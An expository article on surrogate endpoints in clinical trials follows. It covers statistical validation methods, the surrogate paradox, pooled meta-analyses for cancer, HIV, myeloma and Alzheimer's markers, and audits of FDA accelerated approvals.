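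A much larger trial would narrow the interval, but patients with the same marker level might still not be comparable. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but doctors measure the marker after treatment has begun. Suppose a treated patient and an untreated one both have an LDL level of 130. The treated patient might have been at 180 without the drug, while the other reached 130 without it. They may differ in diet, genes or the state of their arteries, and those differences can make the treatment appear to have an effect beyond its effect on the marker, or hide a real one. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's point that adjusting for a marker in the analysis is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment. A marker can therefore satisfy Prentice's criteria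 without being a cause of the outcome.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Since few markers could be expected to capture a treatment's whole effect, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed to measure how much of it a marker captures. Researchers estimate the effect of treatment on the outcome twice, once without the marker in the statistical model (*b*) and once with it (*b*ₛ). The proportion explained is

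1 − *b*ₛ / *b*

If the marker captures the whole treatment effect, no effect remains after adjusting for the marker, and the proportion explained is 1. Freedman and his coauthors suggested accepting a marker when the lower confidence limit for this proportion exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75.

They tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, an early cholesterol drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. In the drug group, 6.9 percent had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, against 8.8 percent on placebo. The estimated effect of treatment was −0.261 on the log-odds scale and −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol at one year, so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share ran from 7 percent to 591 percent.

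The interval is so wide because the measure is a ratio whose denominator, the total treatment effect, is small and uncertain. The total effect of cholestyramine was only about twice its standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate). In Freedman and colleagues' calculations, even a marker that explains the whole effect has at best a 39 percent chance of passing the 0.5 threshold in such a trial. When the effect is four standard errors, the chance rises to as much as 92 percent. Most trials are still unlikely to pass the 0.75 threshold, for which the chance is at best 25 percent at four standard errors and 73 percent at eight. Buyse and Molenberghs remark that a treatment effect this "massively significant" is rare. An ethics board would also be unlikely to let a trial continue long enough to produce one.

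The proportion also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the same marker explains 50 percent of the effect on the log-odds scale and 73 percent on the excess-odds scale. They acknowledged these problems but still considered the cholesterol result encouraging, at least for drugs that work like cholestyramine. That seems fair if "encouraging" means only that cholesterol explained some of the benefit.

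Buyse and Molenberghs proposed measuring two quantities instead: the ratio of the treatment's effect on the outcome to its effect on the marker, and how closely the marker and outcome are associated among patients on the same treatment. A single trial gives only one value for the ratio, so researchers need many trials to learn whether it stays constant across treatments.

### The surrogate paradox

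A marker that explains only half of a treatment's benefit is still somewhat useful, but one that makes a harmful treatment look beneficial is much worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) used the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves the marker and improving the marker is good for patients, yet the treatment harms them. The paper showed that this could occur even with markers that met several of the formal definitions then in use.

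An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Without treatment, 80 percent of patients have a bad marker. Those patients have a 10 percent risk of death, and everyone else has a 4 percent risk. A drug cuts the share with a bad marker to 20 percent, but in one version of the example it also adds 5 percentage points to every patient's risk of death through a mechanism unrelated to the marker.

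| | No drug | Drug acts only through the marker | Drug also does direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a bad marker | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Risk of death, bad marker | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Risk of death, good marker | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Overall risk of death | 8.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |

The overall risk without the drug is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 percent. Improving the marker lowers this risk by 3.6 points, but the drug's direct harm raises it by more. In every column, patients with a good marker do better than patients with a bad one, so a doctor who looked only at treated patients would notice nothing unusual. A trial that measured only the marker would show the same fall, from 80 to 20 percent, whether the drug reduced deaths or increased them.

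If the direct harm is 3 points instead of 5, the drug is mildly beneficial and lowers the overall risk from 8.8 to 8.2 percent. The proportion explained is then 3.6 divided by 0.6, or 600 percent. Values above 100 percent can therefore indicate harm from the drug that the marker misses, not just sampling noise.

The most obvious cause of the paradox is that the drug harms patients directly. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that there are two others. A third factor may influence both the marker and the outcome, so that the marker affects the outcome much less than their correlation suggests, or not at all. Or the drug may improve the marker in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it.

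Suppose that among 100 patients the marker is irrelevant for 60, whose risk of death is always 4 percent. For the other 40, the risk is 14 percent with a bad marker and 4 percent with a good one. Half of each group, 50 patients in all, starts with a bad marker. Without treatment, about 6 of the 100 die. A drug then corrects the marker in all 30 of the bad-marker patients for whom it is irrelevant, but turns it from good to bad in 10 of those for whom it matters. Only 30 patients now have a bad marker, so someone who applied the original death rates (8 percent with a bad marker, 4 percent with a good one) would expect 5.2 deaths. The real figure is 7, even though the drug affects survival only through the marker.

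Averages can hide harm even when there is no paradox overall. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines an individual version, in which the treatment harms more people on the outcome than on the marker. For example, a drug might prevent 50 deaths and cause 10 without worsening anyone's marker. Deaths would fall overall, and researchers could not detect the 10 it caused from the marker data. They can calculate limits on how common such cases are, but they usually can't count them, because they never see the same patient both with and without treatment.

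### Conditions that rule the paradox out

There are conditions under which the paradox cannot happen. Jeremy Taylor and Yue Wang set out three in 2002, and later work, including Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, still relies on them. Score the marker and the outcome so that higher is better, and write *m*₀(*s*) and *m*₁(*s*) for the average outcome of untreated and treated patients whose marker value is *s*. The conditions are:

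- **Outcome rises with marker.** *m*₀(*s*) never falls as *s* increases.
- **Upward shift throughout.** For every value *s*, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients has a marker above *s*.
- **No harmful residual effect.** *m*₁(*s*) is at least as high as *m*₀(*s*) for every *s*.

The first step of the proof replaces the untreated patients' marker values with the treated patients' values, but keeps the untreated patients' outcomes at each value. The average outcome can't get worse, because the values have shifted upward and the outcome rises with the marker. The second step replaces the untreated patients' outcomes at each marker value with the treated patients' outcomes. The average can't get worse then either, because there is no harmful residual effect.

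An upward shift throughout the distribution of marker values is a stricter condition than a higher average. The condition fails in Buyse and Molenberghs' counterexample, where patients moved to both extremes and the average marker value could rise or fall depending on how the levels were scored.

"Residual effect" also covers more than the drug's side effects. In the example of the drug that helped the wrong people, treated patients with a bad marker had a 14 percent risk of death, compared with 8 percent for untreated patients with a bad marker. The drug did nothing to these patients directly, but the condition fails because the drug changed which people had a bad marker.

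Marker data alone can confirm only the upward shift. Researchers need outcome data to check that the outcome rises with the marker, and they need outcome data from treated patients to check that there is no harmful residual effect. If a company's trial measures only the marker, it therefore provides no evidence about the condition that failed in both numerical examples.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation does not prove that a drug is harmful. For example, a direct harm of 2 points in the table would violate the condition on residual effects, but the overall risk would still fall from 8.8 to 7.2 percent. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, derived sharper criteria for a marker and outcome that each have two values. The paradox is absent if the observed data meet these criteria. Otherwise,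 a process that includes the paradox could have generated the same data, and researchers can't rule it out without assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

### Carrying a surrogate into a new trial

This theory is easiest to apply to a trial that measured both the marker and the outcome, but such a trial has already shown whether the treatment helped. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, therefore argue that whether the conditions held in that trial is arguably irrelevant, and that they need to hold in the new trial, which measured only the marker. The old trial is still relevant if the new one tests the same drug in similar patients. But different patients, or a different way of giving the treatment, can change the relation between marker and outcome, which earlier methods generally assumed stays the same.

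Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, dropped that assumption for the case of a single earlier trial. They use that trial to estimate two curves, one for treated and one for untreated patients, that give the average outcome at each marker value. They then generate many alternative pairs of curves that deviate from the originals by a controlled amount. Applying each pair to the new trial's marker readings gives one possible effect of the treatment on the outcome. The share of these effects that are harmful is called the "resilience probability", so a high value is a bad sign despite the name.

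In the worked example, the drug does net harm if its direct harm exceeds 3.6 points. If analysts assume that the direct effect is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of net harm is about 4 percent. If they assume a standard deviation of 4 points, it is about 18 percent. The marker data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the standard deviation the analysts chose.

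Hsiao and Parast acknowledge this weakness, and their 2026 method instead estimates the variation from several completed trials. They fit a typical curve for each treatment group and measure how far individual trials differ from it. They then simulate outcomes for the new trial, for instance 500 times, and count how often the treatment does harm. This is an improvement when the new treatment resembles the old ones, but it assumes that the new trial's curves come from the same family as those of the earlier trials. A drug with a new mechanism may break that assumption. If someone had applied the method to LDL cholesterol using only statin trials, it would presumably have given torcetrapib a low probability of harm.

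*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. Even a perfect randomised trial can't show how each patient's outcome with treatment relates to the same patient's outcome without it. Earlier methods often assumed a convenient relation. This framework considers a range of possible relations and scores the marker by the worst of them. If the data are compatible with the marker and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the score shrinks towards zero, which in effect means the marker should be ignored. The paper demonstrates the method by using the change in kidney function over 18 months to predict the change over two years. A marker that close to its outcome saves only six months, which fits Fleming's remark that surrogates "tend to work best where you need them the least".

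More accurate prediction does not remove the need for these assumptions. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers could run the model on ECGs from before and after treatment and treat the difference as the drug's effect. They can test some of the assumptions behind this, such as whether the treated patients' ECGs resemble those the model learned from. However well the model predicts heart failure in untreated people, though, researchers can't test without outcomes whether the ECG reflects everything the drug does to the risk of heart failure. They can identify this assumption mathematically, but they need knowledge of the drug or patients' outcomes to support it.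 Where they can't justify it, Dean and colleagues recommend measuring the real outcome in a small number of patients and using the results to correct the predictions. That is practical only if the outcome is common enough to occur in a small sample.

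## Pooled analyses that accept or reject a surrogate

A single trial can rarely show whether a marker meets Prentice's criteria, so in the late 1990s statisticians began comparing results across trials. They check whether the drugs that improve a marker most also help patients most. Researchers who want FDA to validate a marker now typically pool trials this way.

### One point for each trial

Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes described the method in 1997 and tried it on CD4 counts in AIDS trials. Each trial becomes one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the marker along the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome up the vertical axis. When both are times to an event, such as tumour growth and death, statisticians plot the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is zero if the treatment does nothing. They then fit a line through the points:

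effect on outcome = *a* + *b* × effect on marker + error

For a good marker, *a* is close to zero, so the line predicts no benefit from a drug that leaves the marker unchanged. The slope *b* clearly differs from zero, and the errors are small. The usual summary of how well the line fits is the trial-level R²:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the effects on the outcome)

An R² of 1 means that every trial lies exactly on the regression line, and 0 means that the effect on the marker does not help predict the effect on the outcome. Some papers report the correlation R instead, which makes the same relationship look stronger, since an R of 0.7 is an R² of 0.49.

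In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues extended the method to use every patient's records, so that it also measures the individual-level association. This is the link between marker and outcome across patients, after adjusting for their trial and treatment. In a briefing on a cancer marker for its outside advisers, FDA (2024) expresses this association as an odds ratio. Suppose three quarters of patients with a good marker result go four years without their cancer growing (odds of 3 to 1), compared with one third of other patients (odds of 1 to 2). The odds ratio is then 3 divided by 0.5, or 6.

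A single trial can show an individual-level association, and such associations are often strong. But they may only mean that the patients who responded well had milder disease to begin with, as probably happened in CAST. Someone deciding whether to approve a drug needs the trial-level association.

### How large an effect on the marker is enough

A company also needs to know how much a new drug must improve the marker before anyone can expect the drug to help patients. In 2006, Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the marker for which the 95 percent prediction interval for the drug's effect on the outcome includes only benefit.

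Suppose past trials show that a drug's effect on death is half its effect on progression, on the log hazard scale, and that the predicted effect on death has a standard error of 0.1. For the 95% prediction interval to exclude no benefit, the predicted effect on death must exceed 1.96 × 0.1, or 0.196. The effect on progression must be twice that, or more than about 0.39, which corresponds to a hazard ratio for progression below about 0.68.

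A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.75 for progression misses this threshold. Its predicted hazard ratio for death is 0.87, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.05, so it might not prolong life. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.60 for progression meets the threshold, and its predicted hazard ratio for death is 0.77, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.94. If the standard error were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be a hazard ratio of 0.46, which few cancer drugs achieve.

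This calculation treats the new drug's effect on the marker as known exactly. A real trial only estimates that effect, so the estimate has to exceed the threshold by some margin.

The German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefit of new drugs for the country's health insurance system, has set cut-offs for the correlation (R). According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (Van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026), IQWiG considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower 95 percent confidence limit for R is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper limit is 0.70 or less. Otherwise, the surrogate's validity is unclear, but IQWiG can still draw a conclusion if the drug's effect on the surrogate is clearly beyond the surrogate threshold effect.

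A lower limit of 0.85 is hard to meet. By the textbook formula for the uncertainty of a correlation, a surrogate with an observed R of 0.95 would need about 15 trials to pass. One with an R of 0.90 would need more than 80, and hardly any disease has that many trials of comparable drugs.

Many companies don't attempt this kind of validation. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, reviewed cancer drug appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the health service in England and Wales should pay for. Companies relied on 37 surrogates across 18 appraisals. They supported 11 with evidence from randomised trials, 7 with observational studies and 12 with clinical opinion, and gave no support for the other 7. The appraisal documents quantified how an effect on the surrogate would translate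 into an effect on the outcome in only two cases. One used a surrogate threshold effect, a hazard ratio of 0.77 for the cancer's return. The drug's hazard ratio was 0.57, which comfortably met the threshold.

### Progression-free survival in two cancers

In 2007 Buyse and colleagues pooled ten trials, with 3,089 patients in total, of older chemotherapy for advanced colorectal cancer. The correlation between effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival was 0.99. It fell to 0.74 when they left out one unusually influential trial, but survival in three later trials was within the range they predicted. They concluded that progression-free survival was an acceptable surrogate.

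In 2015 Qian Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with 22 newer trials and over 16,000 patients. The trial-level R² was about 0.5 (an R of about 0.7), which falls in IQWiG's unclear range. Patients in the newer trials had more treatments available after their cancer grew, and those treatments also affect how long people live, so the same marker had become less reliable.

In 2008, Burzykowski and colleagues pooled 11 trials of advanced breast cancer with 3,953 patients. Across patients, progression-free survival and overall survival had a correlation of 0.69. Across trials, the correlation was 0.48, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 1.30. (The upper limit exceeds 1, the maximum possible correlation, because the formula is approximate.) The team concluded that it could not show progression-free survival to be a good surrogate. The result does not show that it is a bad one either,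 because the interval runs from a moderate negative correlation to a perfect positive one.

The second company to give NICE a numerical estimate of how its surrogate related to survival was selling trastuzumab deruxtecan, a breast cancer drug. According to Wheaton and Bujkiewicz, the company estimated that a 5-month gain in median progression-free survival would extend survival by about 8.7 months. The drug had delayed progression by 17.9 months, which at that rate implies about 31 months of extra survival. When the trial reported its survival results in 2024, median survival was 52.6 months with the drug and 42.7 months in the comparison group, a gain of about 10 months, or a third of the implied benefit.

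### Viral load in HIV

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, is one of FDA's validated surrogates, but in a pooled analysis published in 2000, an international group of researchers called short-term changes in it an imperfect surrogate. The analysis covered 16 trials of early HIV drugs with 13,045 participants, of whom 3,146 had measurements after 24 weeks of treatment. For every tenfold fall in viral load, the rate of AIDS or death was 51 percent lower, a strong individual-level association. The association was less clear across trials, where two comparisons could show similar differences in viral load but different clinical results.

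The FDA had already decided to rely on viral load after an analysis of trials with more than 5,000 patients. In those trials, larger and longer-lasting drops in viral load were associated with less disease across several drug classes.

FDA's decision looks right, and the weaker trial-level result has a plausible explanation. The 16 trials compared drugs of a single class, most of which suppressed the virus only partly and temporarily. If all the treatments have similar effects on a marker, chance variation in the outcome obscures any relationship between the effects on the marker and the effects on the outcome. A marker can then have a low R² and still be good at telling a weak drug from a strong one. Modern combinations keep the virus undetectable for years, a far larger effect than any in that analysis. The biological case is also unusually strong, because the marker measures the virus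 that causes the disease.

### Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma

Treatment of multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, has improved so much that older endpoints are becoming impractical. FDA's draft guidance *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) puts median survival after diagnosis at 7 to 10 years. More than 90 percent of newly diagnosed patients respond to new treatments, so a company would need a very large trial to show a better response rate.

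Laboratories can now detect one cancer cell among 100,000 normal marrow cells. Patients are negative for minimal residual disease (MRD) if a test this sensitive finds no cancer. The marker combines MRD negativity with a complete response, which means that standard tests also find no cancer.

Two research groups asked FDA to accept the marker. One, at the University of Miami, found an odds ratio of 4.72 between MRD negativity and progression-free survival in 4,907 newly diagnosed patients, according to Oncology Nursing News' *FDA's ODAC Supports MRD as an End Point for Approval*. The other, an international team called i2TEAMM, obtained patient records from 20 trials. FDA combined the two groups' data and did its own analysis. These are its results for MRD-negative complete response at 12 months as a surrogate for progression-free survival:

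| Patients | Comparisons (patients) | Individual-level odds ratio | Trial-level R² | Surrogate threshold odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, fit for a stem cell transplant | 13 (4,993) | 3.39 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 4.95 |
| New, not fit for a transplant | 7 (3,974) | 7.30 | 0.82 to 0.83 | 2.12 |
| Relapsed | 4 (1,835) | 7.67 | about 0 | none |

(The ranges for R² come from two ways of fitting the line.)

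In relapsed patients the individual-level association is the strongest of all, but the trial-level association is absent. The trial-level R² comes from only four comparisons, so it doesn't show that the marker fails in relapsed disease. By the textbook formula, a correlation of 0.1 from four points has a confidence interval from about −0.95 to 0.97. The odds ratios are also unstable, because in several trials fewer than 5 percent of the control patients ever reached the marker.

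i2TEAMM had set its own standard for a validated surrogate, an R² of at least 0.8 with a lower confidence limit of at least 0.6. Only the patients unfit for a transplant met it, and only at 12 months. The team itself concluded that MRD could not fully replace progression-free survival. Against overall survival, FDA found no demonstrated trial-level association in any of the three groups.

The thresholds are also demanding. If 20 percent of the control group become MRD-negative with a complete response, a new drug would have to raise this to about 35 percent in patients unfit for a transplant and to 55 percent in those fit for one.

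In April 2024, FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 that the evidence supported using minimal residual disease (MRD) as a marker for accelerated approval. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) attribute the vote mainly to the patient-level data and the marker's biological plausibility. A few members considered the evidence in relapsed disease weaker, and some worried that trials designed around MRD would miss part of a drug's toxicity. The vote is easier to defend because it concerned accelerated rather than regular approval.

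Two approvals in 2026 used the marker. In January, FDA (2026) approved a combination including daratumumab for newly diagnosed patients who could not have a transplant. The MRD negativity rate was 52.3 percent with daratumumab and 34.8 percent without it. The trial also had a hazard ratio of 0.60 for progression-free survival, so FDA did not have to rely on the marker.

FDA (2026) granted iberdomide accelerated approval for relapsed myeloma on 13 August, in combination with daratumumab and dexamethasone. Among the first 420 patients, 41 percent of those on iberdomide reached an MRD-negative complete response, compared with 21 percent on a standard combination. The manufacturer called it the first approval in relapsed myeloma to rest on this marker, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Grants Accelerated Approval to Bristol Myers Squibb's Zenbexus for Multiple Myeloma*.

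Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 2.7. FDA's briefing gave no threshold for relapsed patients alone, and its thresholds for all patients together ranged from 3.25 to 3.82. The pooled data therefore didn't justify a confident prediction that iberdomide would delay progression.

In October the company announced that iberdomide had more than doubled median progression-free survival, from 20 months without it to 42 months with it, with a hazard ratio of 0.49 among 800 patients (McCormick, 2026, *Iberdomide Regimen Cuts RRMM Progression Risk by 51%, Trial Finds*). This is a success for the marker in the group with the least evidence, though it adds only one data point to the previous four. The announcement gave no result for overall survival. In the earlier analysis, severe infections affected 39 percent of patients on iberdomide and 22 percent of those not taking it.

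### Amyloid in Alzheimer's disease

Researchers disagree more sharply about amyloid plaque reduction, which FDA first accepted as a surrogate when it approved aducanumab in 2021. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. Most of them work for Biogen, which developed aducanumab, though Molenberghs is also a coauthor. They point out that the first antibodies against amyloid removed little plaque and did not slow the disease. Later antibodies removed much more, and two of them, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed decline in large trials.

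Sarah Ackley and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion in 2021. They pooled 14 trials and estimated how much cognition improves for a given reduction in amyloid on a brain scan. A reduction of 0.1 units on the standard scan measure was associated with an improvement of 0.03 points on a 30-point cognitive test (interval −0.06 to 0.1). But most of the drugs in those trials had removed little amyloid, and results from the large lecanemab and donanemab trials were not yet available. The analysis could rule out a large benefit from a small reduction in plaque, but it provided little evidence about the effect of removing most of the plaque.

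Two large trials of another antibody, gantenerumab, show why more data haven't ended the argument. The drug lowered amyloid by 66 and 56 centiloids (a standard unit for these scans) more than placebo, about as much as lecanemab's 59. On an 18-point dementia scale, patients on gantenerumab declined by 0.31 and 0.19 points less than those on placebo, and neither difference was statistically significant. The difference for lecanemab was 0.45 points, which was significant.

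Chen and colleagues count the gantenerumab results as support for amyloid, because the clinical effects are consistent with those of other drugs. A sceptic can reply that equal plaque removal should have brought equal benefits. The confidence intervals overlap, so the data fit both readings. The evidence is good enough to say that drugs which clear most of the plaque tend to slow decline slightly, but not to predict from a scan which of two such drugs will help patients more.

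### Later treatment and new kinds of drug

A trial's position on the graph also depends on what treatment the control group can get later. If control patients can't get the new drug once their cancer grows, they die sooner and the drug appears to prolong life more. Van de Weerdt and colleagues found this problem throughout the trials of newer hormone drugs for prostate cancer. In the trials that gave abiraterone early, between 42 and 78 percent of the control patients who had further treatment never received abiraterone, although it was known to prolong life in advanced disease. A line fitted through such trials would overstate the survival benefit in a country where every patient eventually gets the drug.

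A surrogate that predicts outcomes well among similar drugs may also fail for one with a new mechanism, as LDL cholesterol did for torcetrapib. FDA acknowledges this in a footnote to its draft guidance on myeloma. The pooled analyses included no trials of CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors engineer a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer, and FDA does not know whether the results apply to it. Companies most want surrogates for new kinds of treatment like this, which have the fewest completed trials to pool.

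### A simulation in which the right answer was known

A more basic problem with the method is that similar analyses of the same marker can reach very different conclusions. This happened in cancer screening, where three recent reviews pooled 33, 39 and 57 trials to assess diagnoses of advanced cancer, the marker in Prentice's main example.

In *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) simulated screening trials, choosing in advance whether advanced stage was a valid surrogate. When it was valid, screening saved lives entirely by catching cancers before they were advanced. When it was invalid, screening caught the same cancers early, but they remained just as deadly, so it saved no lives.

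The average correlation across trials was 0.61 for the valid marker and 0.41 for the invalid one. But in lung cancer the invalid marker had a correlation of 0.67, higher than the valid marker's 0.58 in breast cancer. With enough trials like these, the valid marker's confidence interval would narrow around 0.61, and IQWiG's cut-off would classify a perfect marker as invalid.

Chance accounts for both errors. Screening has a small effect on deaths, so random variation scatters the points even when the marker is perfect. The points for a worthless marker can line up because a group that happens to include more people with advanced cancer will also tend to have more deaths, whether or not screening works.

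The fitted line was more informative than the correlation. For a 15 percent reduction in advanced cancer, the upper confidence limit for the relative risk of death averaged 0.93 with the valid marker and 1.03 with the invalid one. This result favours the surrogate threshold effect, which uses the line, over cut-offs for R. The simulation used the simplest form of the method. The Daniels and Hughes model, which is designed to allow for random error in each trial's estimates, should be less prone to these mistakes. However, the fuller versions of the method need patient records, which researchers can no longer obtain for many old screening trials.

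A surrogate that fits past trials perfectly can still mislead, as Sasieni and colleagues show with a thought experiment. Suppose several screening trials differ only in how many of the invited people attend. Attendance will then predict the reduction in deaths almost perfectly. Now suppose that attendance in the next trial is excellent, but the clinics are so overwhelmed that nobody is diagnosed before symptoms appear, and screening saves no one.

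They recommend testing the causal steps separately instead. Researchers would use cancer registries to check whether early-stage patients survive longer, and then whether this also holds for the tumours the screening test can detect. Once a screening programme began, they would monitor how quickly patients got treatment, and they would still follow the original trial long enough to count deaths. Much of this work can start before a trial has finished. A pooled analysis of a new kind of screening has to wait for several trials, which by then will already have shown whether the screening saves lives.

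## Audits of accelerated approval and the rule changes they led to

FDA can grant accelerated approval based on an unvalidated marker because a confirmatory trial is supposed to show later that the drug benefits patients. Since the mid-2010s, several research groups have checked how often that happens. They list every accelerated approval from a given period, then look up whether the company finished the trial, what the trial measured and how FDA responded to the result.

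### How many approvals last

FDA approves a drug for a particular use, such as melanoma that has spread, and one drug can receive several accelerated approvals. Auditors therefore usually count uses rather than drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) covers 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, FDA had converted 102 of them (61 percent) to regular approval, 30 (18 percent) had lost their approval, and 34 were still waiting for a decision. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

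Counting undecided cases makes withdrawal look rarer than it is. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers almost the same list, with one more approval and one more withdrawal. It leaves out the undecided cases and finds 31 withdrawals among 133 decided ones, or 23 percent. About three in four cancer uses that reach a decision end up with regular approval.

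Defenders of the programme rely on figures like these. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance* (2022) covered approvals for all diseases up to 2021 and found that FDA had converted half of them to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, who wrote the paper and work for the drug company Amgen, judged the programme largely successful. FDA staff were similarly positive in 2018, when they reviewed 93 cancer uses from the programme's first 25 years and found that 51 had confirmed benefit and only 5 had lost their approval. They also answered the complaint that early approvals rest on too little safety data. On average, the safety databases were twice the size of those used to judge whether the drugs worked, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

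But conversion is FDA's own decision, so the conversion rate reflects FDA's standard as well as the quality of the drugs. A low withdrawal rate is ambiguous too, because failed drugs may stay on sale. In 2021 Bishal Gyawali and colleagues found that confirmatory trials had missed their main goal for 18 cancer uses of ten drugs. Companies had withdrawn 11 of these uses and FDA had revoked one, but the other six were still on the drugs' labels.

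### Conversions that rest on another surrogate

In 2015, Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad published one of the first audits of survival outcomes. Between 2008 and 2012, the FDA had approved drugs for 36 cancer uses based on surrogate endpoints, some through accelerated approval and some through the regular process. After a median of 4.4 years, trials had shown longer survival for 5 of these uses and no improvement for 18. The other 13 had no survival results.

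Gyawali, Spencer Hey and Aaron Kesselheim then reviewed the same 93 uses as FDA staff. They reported in 2019 that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 uses, about one in five. For another 39, the confirmatory trial had shown an improvement in a surrogate, and in 19 of those it was the same surrogate used for the accelerated approval. FDA's "more than half" and the critics' "one in five" differ because they are based on different definitions of confirmation.

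Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff updated the count in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), which covers 129 uses of 59 drugs approved between 2013 and 2023. They focused on the 46 uses approved by the end of 2017, because those companies had had more than five years to finish a trial. They searched FDA records, the trial registry, company announcements and journals, and counted a benefit only if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life.

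According to *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a press release from the American Association for Cancer Research, 20 of the 46 uses (43 percent) were shown to help patients live longer or better. FDA had converted 29 uses (63 percent) to regular approval, 10 (22 percent) had been withdrawn, and 7 (15 percent) were still awaiting a decision after a median of 6.3 years. At least nine conversions therefore came without evidence that patients lived longer or better.

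The 43 percent figure is a little low because seven of the 46 uses had no efficacy results yet. Excluding them raises the share to about half. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues counted any statistically significant gain, however small.

They also looked at what FDA had relied on for all 48 conversions among the 129 uses:

- overall survival in 19 cases (40 percent)
- progression-free survival in 21 (44 percent)
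- response rate in 7, usually together with how long the responses lasted
- a confirmatory trial with a negative result in 1.

More than half of the conversions therefore rested on another surrogate. The first trial of a cancer drug often has no control group and measures only whether tumours shrink, so a later randomised trial of progression-free survival gives much better evidence that the drug holds the cancer back, and it reveals more side effects. But it does not show whether the drug helps patients live longer or better, which is the question accelerated approval had postponed, and in many cancers the link between progression and survival is weak.

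Edward Cliff, the study's senior author, doesn't think FDA should always insist on survival as the endpoint. In AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, he recommends emphasizing survival in quickly fatal cancers and collecting good quality-of-life data in slower ones, where later treatments obscure a drug's effect on survival. That seems right, though companies would have to collect much better data than they do now. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, cite earlier research which found that fewer than 5 percent of cancer drugs approved between 2000 and 2020 improved quality of life.

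Naci's team did its own count of 90 cancer uses approved between 2012 and 2020. FDA had converted 51 of them, 25 with evidence of longer survival and 26 on the strength of surrogates. Here are the three audits together:

| Audit | Cancer uses | Converted | Withdrawn | Benefit shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyawali and colleagues | 93 (1992–2017) | 55% | 5% | 20% (survival) |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 (2013–2017) | 63% | 22% | 43% (survival or quality of life) |
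| Naci and colleagues | 90 (2012–2020) | 57% | 18% | 30% (survival) |

The first row's figures for conversion and withdrawal are from the FDA staff review. The last column does not show a reliable trend because the studies used different methods. Liu and colleagues counted improvements in quality of life and left out recent approvals, both of which raise the share. Naci and colleagues had no clear survival result for 33 of their 90 uses, so the true share with a survival benefit could be well above 30 percent.

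### Late trials

In 2022 the Inspector General of FDA's parent department examined 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials and found that 35 had trials past their original completion date. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a white paper by Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), lists this among the findings that preceded reform. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues followed 177 trials that FDA had required for approvals between 2012 and mid-2021. Of these, 54 percent missed their due date, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

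Many confirmatory trials are late because they start late. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) reports an analysis of 30 years of government data, which found that 42 percent of the confirmatory studies then outstanding had begun more than a year after approval or had not begun at all. Four studies had not begun more than ten years after approval.

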